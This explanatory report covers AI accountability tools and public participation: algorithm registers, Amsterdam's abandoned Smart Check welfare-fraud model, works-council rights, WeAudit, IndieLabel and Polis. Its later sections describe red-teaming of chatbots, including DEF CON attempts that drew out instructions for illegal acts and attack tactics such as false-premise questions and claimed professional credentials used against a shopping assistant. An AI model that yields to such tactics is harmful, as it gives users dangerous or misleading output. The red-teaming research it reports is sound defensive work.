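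The register was slow to fill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, published in April 2026, gives a total of 125 and reports that by the end of 2025 the government had published records for every eligible tool that departments had identified by March 2025.

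That claim of full coverage applies only to departments, not to the public bodies attached to them. It also depends on departments recognising their own tools, a weakness that registers share with company inventories. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows officials to withhold information that could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat a process. This last exception could matter a good deal for the invented welfare program, because explaining what triggers a flag would help dishonest applicants avoid detection as well as helping honest ones avoid delay.

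The Dutch national register has a wider stated purpose: to inform citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisory bodies, and to make the government easier to control. Some Dutch cities also run their own registers. In 2024 Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which checks the city's administration, concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) put the question to people whose work might lead them to use such a register.

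### What Avola's register entry left out

De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch municipality, which they call by a fictitious name. Its register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They chose Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote from the relevant laws and that legal experts checked; it does not learn from data. The caseworker makes the final decision.

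The study had eight participants: four municipal staff, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office (which investigates citizens' complaints against the city), and two people from civil society organisations. Six took part in three-hour workshops. Each received a large printed map of the parts of the system that the register mentioned, with a few additions by the study's researchers. They marked what was missing, first alone and then together. The method comes from safety engineering in fields such as aviation, where analysts diagram who controls whom and what information the controllers get back, then look for ways that control could fail.

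The register entry listed the datasets, the legal articles that Avola applies, the caseworker's role, and how to complain or request official documents. It also had the word "Yes" beside two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

Staff from the civil society organisations wanted to know who had taken part in those assessments, what they had found, and whether they applied to the version of Avola then in use. They could not tell how the program worked in practice or what the city did with incident reports. One noted that the entry stressed the caseworker's freedom to decide but could not show the conditions of the work, such as time pressure or the need to justify disagreeing with Avola.

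The ombudsman's researchers added the least to the map. They were more interested in how a citizen experiences a decision than in how the system fits together, and one thought the register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". Municipal staff added the political side, which the entry had left out. Aldermen, the city's senior politicians, had commissioned Avola and relied on staff reports when deciding whether to approve a system.

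The municipality then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, in which they found no evidence of rights violations. The assessment gave no error rate for Avola, stating only that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One staff member attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources. Without error figures, an ombudsman or a campaign group would struggle to show that a mistake was part of a pattern, even if they obtained the document through a formal request. The researchers also used the map to work out possible failures, which they did not observe in practice. Out-of-date personal data could lead a caseworker to refuse a valid claim, and the city might then treat each complaint separately and miss the common cause.

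The study included only eight people in one city, none of them caseworkers or welfare applicants, so it cannot represent everyone who might consult a register. A municipality that opens its files to researchers is probably more forthcoming than most. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that listing more systems would satisfy these readers, because the civil society and ombudsman staff mostly wanted the assessments behind the entries. Canada already publishes much of that material. De Troya and colleagues want registers aimed more at intermediaries like these staff, who can interpret technical records and act for the people affected. They also cite research in which registers helped inside government, because officials who must describe an algorithm in public have a reason to find it and check its risks first.

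### Which parts of an audit have tools?

Records and registers supply only some of what an auditor needs. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys software, guides and other resources that support AI audits, and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. It groups the tools by seven stages of an audit. One edition covers 390 tools and the final one covers 435, the figure Kun gives. The counts below come from the edition with 390.

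| Stage | What the tools do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Help auditors find systems and possible harms | 43 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm |
| Standards | State principles, or structure checks and documents | 184 | Model cards |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give controlled access to a developer's models or data | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
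| Data collection | Gather evidence without the developer's help | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, to which users donate data |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and other behaviour | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | Explain results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets |
| Advocacy | Help people organise and press for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

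Standards and performance analysis account for roughly three-quarters of the tools. The standards tools are less practical than their number suggests, because 75 are statements of principle or similar documents and only 8% contain any code or data. Only six help auditors set standards together with affected people. Practitioners found the available frameworks too vague or too narrowly focused on fairness. One government participant described having to assemble open-source tools on their own, which takes expertise to do well.

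External auditors had the most trouble obtaining evidence. For-profit firms built three-quarters of the transparency tools, so the organisations being audited often control the tools used to audit them. External auditors therefore turned to data-collection tools, about three-quarters of which are open source, or wrote their own. A journalist said that programs that collect data from websites "break all the time" and need constant repair.

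The survey relied on public listings, so it probably undercounts the commercial platforms that companies use internally. The researchers searched in English between August 2022 and September 2023 and mostly found Western tools. The count also does not measure how good the tools are or how many people use them. The interviews nevertheless support the main finding, and *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025) repeats it, naming harms discovery, communication and advocacy as the neglected areas.

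New methods do not always become established practice. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits of whole AI systems, and almost two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The shortage of communication tools also has practical effects. New York's bias audits, for example, reported ratios without explaining them.

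## How do workers and affected people influence a decision about an AI system?

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began developing Smart Check, a model that scored benefit applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. An advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city to stop. The city changed the model and went ahead, then abandoned the project in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants. It gave its models and documents to journalists, so outsiders can see what happened to the council's objections.

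### The Participation Council's advice

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first reading, flag fewer people and catch more real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

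The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Staff could see how much each fact added to the score.

The Participation Council was a standing body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Rules published in Gemeenteblad (2015), the official gazette of Dutch municipalities, appear to have governed it. They reserved at least a third of the seats for recipients sitting as individuals. They also required the city's executive to consider the council's advice explicitly, but did not require the executive to follow it.

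City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work began. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they explained its purpose, data and bias checks, then answered questions. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the experiment.

| The council's objection | What followed |
|---|---|
| Treating age and some other facts as signs of fraud is discriminatory | The city removed age and other variables that could cause bias |
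| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | The city took more care to show that it used the data responsibly |
| The city applies algorithms to citizens without transparency or democratic control | The city told elected councillors about the pilot in March 2023 and put the model on the public register that spring |
| The city should stop | The city continued to a pilot |

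The second objection rested on the council's figure that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score about 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes, so it might have found more than 30 cases worth checking, but most of the people it scored would still have done nothing wrong.

The council then stopped meeting the team. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought it would never have supported the project, because its members were emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, since a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government had resigned over the affair in 2021. Similar resistance has appeared outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*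 summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the technology.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The people it most directly affected were the only consulted group that formally opposed it at this stage.

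### Testing the model

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts found that the first model was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that took part in the investigation, published figures showing how much this finding depends on the measure of bias used.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
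| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures. On the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. When groups differ in how often their applications contain real problems, a model that treats them equally on one measure will generally treat them unequally on another. Choosing a measure is therefore a judgement about which harm matters most, and a benefit recipient can make that judgement as well as a data scientist can. Neither the city's account nor the journalists' describes the Participation Council taking part in that choice.

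The analysts tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases with real problems, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among cases without problems. This weakened the association in the training data between problems and facts common among non-Western applicants. It nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and the model became less fair to parents.

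The city then used the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model led to more. It was about as good as caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags without necessarily removing the bias.

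The city gives a more favourable account. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The journalists' figures also have a weakness, because privacy law required the journalists to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not reproduce all its earlier results. The journalists' figures are still the better evidence because they include error rates for each group.

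### How far the objections mattered

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights specialist who advised the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. He later said other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot with "enormous bias". The elected city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

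The Participation Council most clearly affected the variables, and its effect on the final decision is harder to establish. In its account, the city calls citizen participation "crucial" and notes that councillors' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, which had warned of discrimination 20 months earlier. That warning may have made politicians more alert to bias, but the alderman gave the pilot's results as the reason for the decision. If the error rates had been equal, the objection that the scoring was disproportionate would still have applied, but nothing suggests that it would have stopped the project. De Koning's team wanted another year of testing even after the poor results.

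With a veto, the council could have spared applicants the pilot and saved part of the roughly €500,000 that the city estimates it spent. But a veto in March 2022 might also have kept the city from learning that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city found this while testing the model, when it checked the caseworkers in the same way. After ending Smart Check, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the old system discriminatory.

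She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with problems that Smart Check would not have addressed. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, and recipients had to document every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city had asked the council about a fraud model, so these ideas fell outside the consultation.

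In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The decision cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules for a successor bar people whose membership of the old council had ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), which may be only a term limit. Whatever the motive, the city needed only an ordinary vote to replace its critics' forum.

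### Workers' rights to consultation and consent

Workers can often go to court if an employer does not consult them, a protection the Participation Council lacked. The EU's AI Act requires only that employers notify workers about high-risk systems, but national labour law can go further.

In Germany, employees of a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss the consequences for staff. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council assessing AI needs an outside expert, so the council does not have to prove the need.

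The council's strongest right is to refuse consent when an employer wants to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. In the invented logistics company, a hiring program that logged how many CVs each recruiter read would need the council's consent. The council must also consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including when AI draws them up.

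A works council's right to consent on monitoring does not cover all uses of AI. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts whose data the employer could not see, so the court found no monitoring.

French works councils have a weaker right. Companies with at least 50 employees must consult them before introducing important new technology, but can ignore their opinion. Even so, courts have suspended AI tools when employers introduced them before completing the consultation. In January 2024 a company presented several AI applications to its council, which went to court to obtain a proper consultation. The company eventually began one but started using the tools before it ended, telling the court in Nanterre that this was only a pilot phase. According to National Law Review's *Deployment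 of AI in the Workplace in France* (2025), the court decided in February 2025 that giving the tools to employees was real use, and suspended them until the consultation was complete. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the company also had to pay a fine.

In July 2025, a court in Créteil decided a second case, described in L&E Global's *France* (2025). A trade-press publisher had introduced AI tools to help draft articles and refused to consult its workers' council about their effect on working conditions. The court suspended the tools until the publisher consulted the council. A later appeal ruling, reported in Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), also suspended AI tools for lack of consultation.

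Employers have also won in court. In February 2026 a Paris court held that Copilot 365, Microsoft's assistant for office work, was not an important enough project to require consultation, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. The outcome seems to depend on how much a tool changes people's work. This test is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because their effect on a job may become clear only after months of use.

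A union can also negotiate rules in a collective agreement, which binds the employer. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI and obliges them to disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI. In July 2025, after a strike of nearly a year, American video-game performers ratified an agreement that requires their consent before a company makes a digital replica of them. They can suspend that consent during a strike. The writers and performers won these terms because companies needed their work. A welfare applicant has no comparable bargaining power and depends much more on the law or on officials' goodwill.

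### How to run an engagement

Organisers should first decide what participants can change. The Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich ran a participation exercise on digital rights in Amsterdam. Its research brief, IEAI (2025), concluded that clear objectives are essential if people's expectations are to match what the process can deliver. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* similarly asks city staff to state from the start the scope, the citizens' role and how the city will use their input. For the invented city, a useful statement would be: "The city council votes in June on whether to buy this program. It will receive your advice in May and may decide to hire caseworkers instead." Applicants could then judge whether attending is worth their time.

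Recruitment for participatory AI projects often begins with the people who are easiest to reach. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) analysed 37 such projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited the users of a system or the people who created its data, usually through organisations, social media, advertisements and events. AI researchers usually did the recruiting. Some projects left out people who were hard to engage or only indirectly affected, such as patients when the tool was for health workers. Many did not record how they had found participants, so readers cannot tell who was missing. Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so the sample does not show how common each practice is. They interviewed no community groups, which they acknowledge a fuller analysis would need.

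They recommend building relationships with community groups, and supporting institutions that connect these groups with researchers. An organiser who already works with a claimants' association will find it easier to reach people who distrust the city. But an association tends to bring its active members, so the organiser should also look elsewhere. Amsterdam has tried several methods with different strengths:

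| Method | Example in Amsterdam | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Questions about camera images from vehicles that scan the streets | Reaches many people quickly | Respondents had volunteered for a city panel and had limited influence |
| Outreach interview | Conversations in parks and community centres about the city's algorithms | Reaches people who would not attend a meeting | Hard to do on a large scale |
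| Co-design | Work with residents with impaired mobility on a route planner | Users shape the product from the design stage | Slow, and suited to a product the city already intends to build |
| Citizen panel | A panel that follows an image-recognition project throughout | Members gain enough knowledge to question experts | Small, and demands a lot of time |

Payment affects who can afford to take part. *Making AI Inclusive* (2022), published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, states as its first principle that all participation is labour and deserves recognition. It also asks organisers to address differences in power between themselves and participants. Kim and colleagues gave their interviewees $50 gift cards for an hour, and Ajmani and colleagues gave theirs $25. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council received a monthly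 allowance. Organisers who invite benefit recipients should first check whether payment would reduce their benefits.

Participants need information in a form they can use. Van der Vliet asked about Smart Check, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" An organiser could answer by describing a few typical applicants and showing how the system would treat each one, how long a wrong flag would delay their money, and how they could get the flag corrected. A diagram of the model or an average accuracy figure would not answer the question. An expert not employed by the organiser can help participants question the answers. Organisers should also consult participants again when the facts change. The Participation Council gave its advice before the tests of May 2022, so its members could not use the strongest evidence for their case.

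The organisation should reply in writing to each main point, including those it rejects, and name the person who decided. Under Amsterdam's guidance, staff should explain their choices honestly and clearly, but the city has not followed this well in its own Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than a staff member at choosing which applications to investigate, though the pilot supported neither claim. The entry also leaves out the Participation Council's advice.

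### Measuring participants' influence

Smart Check is only one project, and it is unusually well documented. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 published papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They placed projects on a spectrum from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the system. The placement depended on why a project involved people, who took part, in what form, and what was open to change. Most projects were near the consultation end. Participants usually commented on parts of a system whose purpose others had already chosen.

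*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) places most of the published projects it assesses on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

Both reviews depend on what researchers chose to publish. A paper may omit a concession made in a meeting, or overstate a consultation's influence. The papers also come mostly from academic research, where perhaps nobody's job or benefits depend on the result. Neither review covers companies that never describe their work as participatory, and these companies probably give people even less influence.

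Kim and colleagues' newer collection of 37 projects suggests why influence remains limited. Most participation took place while researchers were preparing data or after they had put a system into use, when it is usually too late to change what the system is for. The collection does not independently confirm the earlier reviews, because some of its cases come from Delgado and colleagues' paper.

### Participation as cover and as unpaid labour

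In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation makes a decision look fair or democratic by pointing to people it involved but who could not change it. They also argue that much participation in machine learning is work. People label images, correct a system's errors or supply the text it learns from, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. The organisation gains a better product, and may describe this work as inclusion.

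Partnership on AI accepts the point about labour and responds with recognition and pay. Payment only partly addresses the problem, because a company can pay people properly to label data and still give them no say in how the data is used. It is also hard to pay people who contribute by posting online, whom Ajmani and colleagues describe as reluctant data contributors.

Participants sometimes control the work. Masakhane, a network of researchers and speakers of African languages, built translation systems for more than 30 languages. Speakers without formal training in the field helped to collect texts, train the systems and judge the results, and were credited as co-authors. Kim and colleagues found only a few projects of this kind. Sharing control is also easier in a research project that volunteers started than in a welfare office, which has legal duties and a budget that politicians set.

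Defenders of consultation can also argue that partial influence is better than none. Amsterdam removed age from its model because the Participation Council objected. This helped applicants whom the model would otherwise have flagged for being young, even though the council lost the larger argument. Critics can answer that such improvements make a bad project easier to defend. De Zwart complained that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

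Both sides can find support in Smart Check. The city's guidance for staff presents the Participation Council as an example of valuable input into the algorithm's design and use, but doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop. But the city also published the council's objections on the same platform and gave journalists the means to check its work, which an organisation that wanted only cover would have had little reason to do. The stronger criticism is that when the council questioned whether applicants should be scored at all, the city treated its objections as a list of faults to fix in the scoring.

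### Checks for any exercise

Dates, minutes and changes to a system are better evidence of influence than an organisation's own description of a consultation.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Could the organisation still drop the project when it first asked? | The dates of the first meeting, the budget decision and the contract | It had already signed or spent most of the money |
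| Who could stop the project? | The participants' written powers, or a law they can enforce | Nobody among them, and no duty to reply |
| Who chose the participants? | The method of recruitment and a list of groups that are missing | Only users, customers or the organiser's contacts |
| Could people afford to take part, and to disagree? | Payment, meeting times, who can dismiss them | Unpaid work, or critics who lose their places |
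| Did they see results as well as plans? | Test reports and the dates on which participants received them | One presentation before any testing |
| What changed that the organisation did not already want to change? | Earlier and later versions of the system, with a written reply | Only wording, screens or colours |

The last question is the most revealing but also the hardest for outsiders to answer. A company that simplifies a form after a workshop has conceded nothing to the participants if it already planned to do so. A company can also legitimately refuse a proposal that is unlawful or would harm people who were not present. Its written reply should then name the law or the people concerned, so that others can dispute the reason.

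The Créteil case gives a mixed result on these checks. The publisher consulted its works council too late, but the council could enforce its right and had the tools suspended, although it could not forbid them. To learn whether the journalists influenced anything beyond the timetable, an outsider would need to compare the tools and the rules for using them before the consultation with those adopted afterwards.

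## How does software combine the judgments of many people?

A works council or citizen panel can hear from a few dozen people, but an organisation that wants the views of hundreds needs software to collect them. How the software should combine those views depends on what the organisation will use them for. One person's report may be enough to identify a fault in an AI system, even if nobody else noticed it. To write rules that people with different views can accept, the organisation has to count votes and decide whose disagreement should block a rule.

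### Collecting faults from users

Several companies have invited the public to search for faults in their AI systems. In 2021 Twitter offered bounties for finding bias in the program that cropped users' pictures, and OpenAI later ran a contest for reports of bad ChatGPT answers. At DEF CON, an annual hacking conference, over 2,000 people, many of them students or researchers, tried to make several large AI companies' chatbots misbehave. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports that some of the chatbots gave instructions for illegal acts. Such events produce many attempts, but practitioners who involve users in audits have told researchers that they struggle to guide the users and to turn what the users find into fixes.

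Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website to deal with both problems. In early trials, users sensed something was wrong with an AI-generated picture but could not explain what. The website lets them test Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions, or prompts, into pictures. It organises the work into six activities across two loops, Investigate and Deliberate.

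In the Investigate loop, users *explore* by typing prompts and *inspect* the pictures, and they can view the results of two prompts side by side. One participant from Pakistan noticed a problem with the pictures for "Pakistani people" only after comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Users then *reflect* on whom the pictures might harm. The site offers 50 examples from expert audits, each with a suggestion to look for similar harms to themselves or people they care about. Users *report* the fault by describing on a form what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the fault. In the Deliberate loop, other users *discuss* the report on a forum and *verify* it in a short survey. Reflecting and reporting belong to both loops, and a comment on the forum can lead someone to go back and try new prompts.

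Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students at an American university, who audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. The students wrote 164 reports, about three-quarters of which compared prompts, and 17 students posted 62 comments. The researchers also paid 84 crowdworkers to verify the reports. On average, 80% of the verifiers said they could understand why the reporter considered the pictures harmful.

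The reports covered a narrow range of harms. Of the labels that students used for affected groups, 37% were race and 32% gender. The site showed which subjects other people had neglected, which led one student to look at disability, but coverage remained very uneven. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported more faults for each prompt they tried, though those who viewed many often submitted close variations on them. Some of the reports therefore repeated what experts already knew.

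A majority vote can hide a real fault. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm described in a report, but most of the crowdworkers verifying it did not. The researchers suspect that the people who filed these reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the verifiers. A company that discarded every report the majority rejected would have lost these reports. Several of the ten practitioners interviewed thought the forum could help, because people who disagreed there gave their reasons.

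The practitioners all found the reports useful and said they could imagine adding parts of the site to their own work. Some would prioritize reports that surprised other users, and one explained that such cases could attract press attention. Deng and colleagues point out that this priority serves the company's interests more than those of the people harmed. The study shows that people with little training can write reports that professionals value. It does not show that the reports lead to repairs, because the students had tested somebody else's model and the practitioners had no reason to repair anything. Students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report, so a company that paid only for reports would not pay for most of that work.

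### Extending a few labels to a whole dataset

Some faults are visible only across thousands of cases. A program that classifies the sentiment of online comments may regularly misread one community's slang, but no member of that community has time to check every comment. IndieLabel, which Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a person with no technical training label a small sample and then estimates how that person would label the rest. It uses collaborative filtering, which online shops and film services use to predict what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers.

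Suppose a user labels 20 of 10,000 comments, many of which other people have already labelled. She agrees with one earlier labeller on 18 of the 20 and with another on nine. When the software predicts her labels for the other 9,980 comments, it gives much more weight to the first labeller. She can then look for a pattern in the comments where the predictions differ most from the program's classifications.

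According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), a paper on testing by communities, the work on IndieLabel showed that people without technical training can lead an investigation of a whole system if they have help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence. But the software only predicts the user's judgments. If few earlier labellers resemble her, which is most likely for members of small groups, it relies on people who see the comments differently. She should therefore label some of the remaining comments herself and count how often the predictions were wrong before she reports a fault in the system she is investigating.

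### AI agents as assistants to the auditors

Human testers can try only a tiny fraction of what people might ask a chatbot. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, a system that adds AI agents to WeAudit's process and tests a shopping assistant that recommends products. The eight researchers, three of whom work at eBay, decided for each step whether an agent should do it, help with it or have no part in it.

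| Step | What the AI agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Suggests three tests, with reasons | Uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Nothing | Reads the assistant's answer and decides whether to go on |
| Reflect | Marks possible failures and rates the risk | Confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | Drafts a report | Edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | Groups the reports by tactic, type of failure and product | Nothing |
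| Review | Nothing | Decides which findings matter |

In February 2026, 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, used the system for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started with each version. Attack success, the share of a student's tests that made the shopping assistant fail, averaged 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either time.

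The students decided for themselves whether a test had succeeded, so the rise may have come from the agents helping them find more faults or from the agents making them readier to call an answer a fault. The severity ratings are consistent with the second explanation, since students rated 43% of their tests as high or critical with the agents' help and 14% without it. The researchers recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which version each student used, but they did not do this themselves.

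The evidence for wider coverage is stronger. With the agents' help, the average student tried 3.3 tactics instead of 2.5 and covered 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5. The tactics included claiming a professional qualification and asking a question based on a false claim. The small rise in types of failure was not statistically significant. But the students as a group had already tried every tactic on the researchers' list without help. The agents increased the median number of students who tried each tactic from 10 to 21.5. A company with 70 testers would therefore mainly gain repetition, which has some value because a tactic that fails once may work the next time. A company with three testers might gain tactics that none of them would have thought of.

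Students did much less of the judging when they had help from AI. The Detector, the agent that looked for failures, flagged a failure in 275 of 310 tests. The students chose the same type of failure as the Detector in 264 of those 275 tests and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that with the AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

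The students counted only 51 of the 310 tests as successful attacks, so they must have rejected most of the Detector's flags in their final verdicts, even where they left its label in place. A manager who later counted the failure labels in these records would therefore find about five times as many faults as one who counted successful attacks.

The agents' suggestions for tests appear to do more good than harm. Six students said the suggestions narrowed their own ideas, but 24 said they led them to attacks they might not have imagined. The drafted verdicts and reports are harder to justify. Companies ask ordinary users to audit AI because of what those users notice from their own lives, and an unedited model-written report may contain little of that. A company could ask testers to record their own verdict before showing them the Detector's, although the study did not try this.

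The researchers then showed an improved version, with a dashboard of the students' results, to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. The practitioners disagreed about which faults to deal with first. One started with the most severe, another with the most frequent, and a third with privacy and fairness problems, however rare. They also wanted to know who had taken part, what the students had tested, and whether a failure came from the model or from a missing safety filter. One asked to replay a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked.

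The practitioners also wanted to examine the agents. One asked whether the suggested tests reflected the latest attacks, and another worried that such suggestions tend to become alike. Some warned that a model used to test another may share its blind spots. In this study, the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. A company that uses such a system repeatedly needs to record the version of each agent. Otherwise, a fall in the number of faults found could mean either that the product has improved or that the Detector has got worse.

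### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a free, open-source website for large consultations, in development since 2012. An organiser posts a question and a set of starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but cannot reply to one another, which prevents long quarrels. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software turns the votes into groups and scores.

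The software records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the voters differ most, to place everyone on a flat map where people who voted alike appear close together. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the division with the most compact and distinct groups. It uses no information about participants other than their votes.

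For each group, the software estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agreements with a statement and divides by the number of votes plus 2, counting disagreements and passes as votes. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few unanimous votes from being treated as certainty. A statement with no votes gets 0.5, one with two agreements from two votes gets 0.75, and one with 100 agreements from 100 votes gets 0.99. The software multiplies the groups' figures to get a score between 0 and 1, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus.

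Suppose the invented city uses Polis to ask how its welfare office should treat flagged applications, and the participants' votes divide them into groups of 100 and 50.

| Statement | Group of 100 | Group of 50 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate before paying | 95 agree | 20 agree | 77% | 96/102 × 21/52 = 0.38 |
| Pay after two weeks and investigate later | 80 agree | 30 agree | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |

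Investigating first would rank higher in an ordinary count, but Polis ranks the other statement higher because most people in both groups accept it. The group of 50 affects the score as much as the group of 100. This is deliberate, because Small and colleagues want to protect minorities from "tyranny of the majority".

Their main example is a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the software divided them into supporters and opponents of the company. Both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance and that the rules should be fair. Responses depended a good deal on wording. Opponents of Uber rejected a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

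### What the organiser and the software decide

The score depends on how many groups the software finds, because that number determines which minorities can lower a statement's score. Suppose the software had divided the city's group of 100 into groups of 70 and 30. All 70 agree with paying after two weeks, but only 10 of the 30 do. In contrast, 67 of the 70 and 28 of the 30 agree with investigating first. The votes are the same as before, but paying after two weeks now scores 0.20 and investigating first scores 0.35, so the ranking reverses again.

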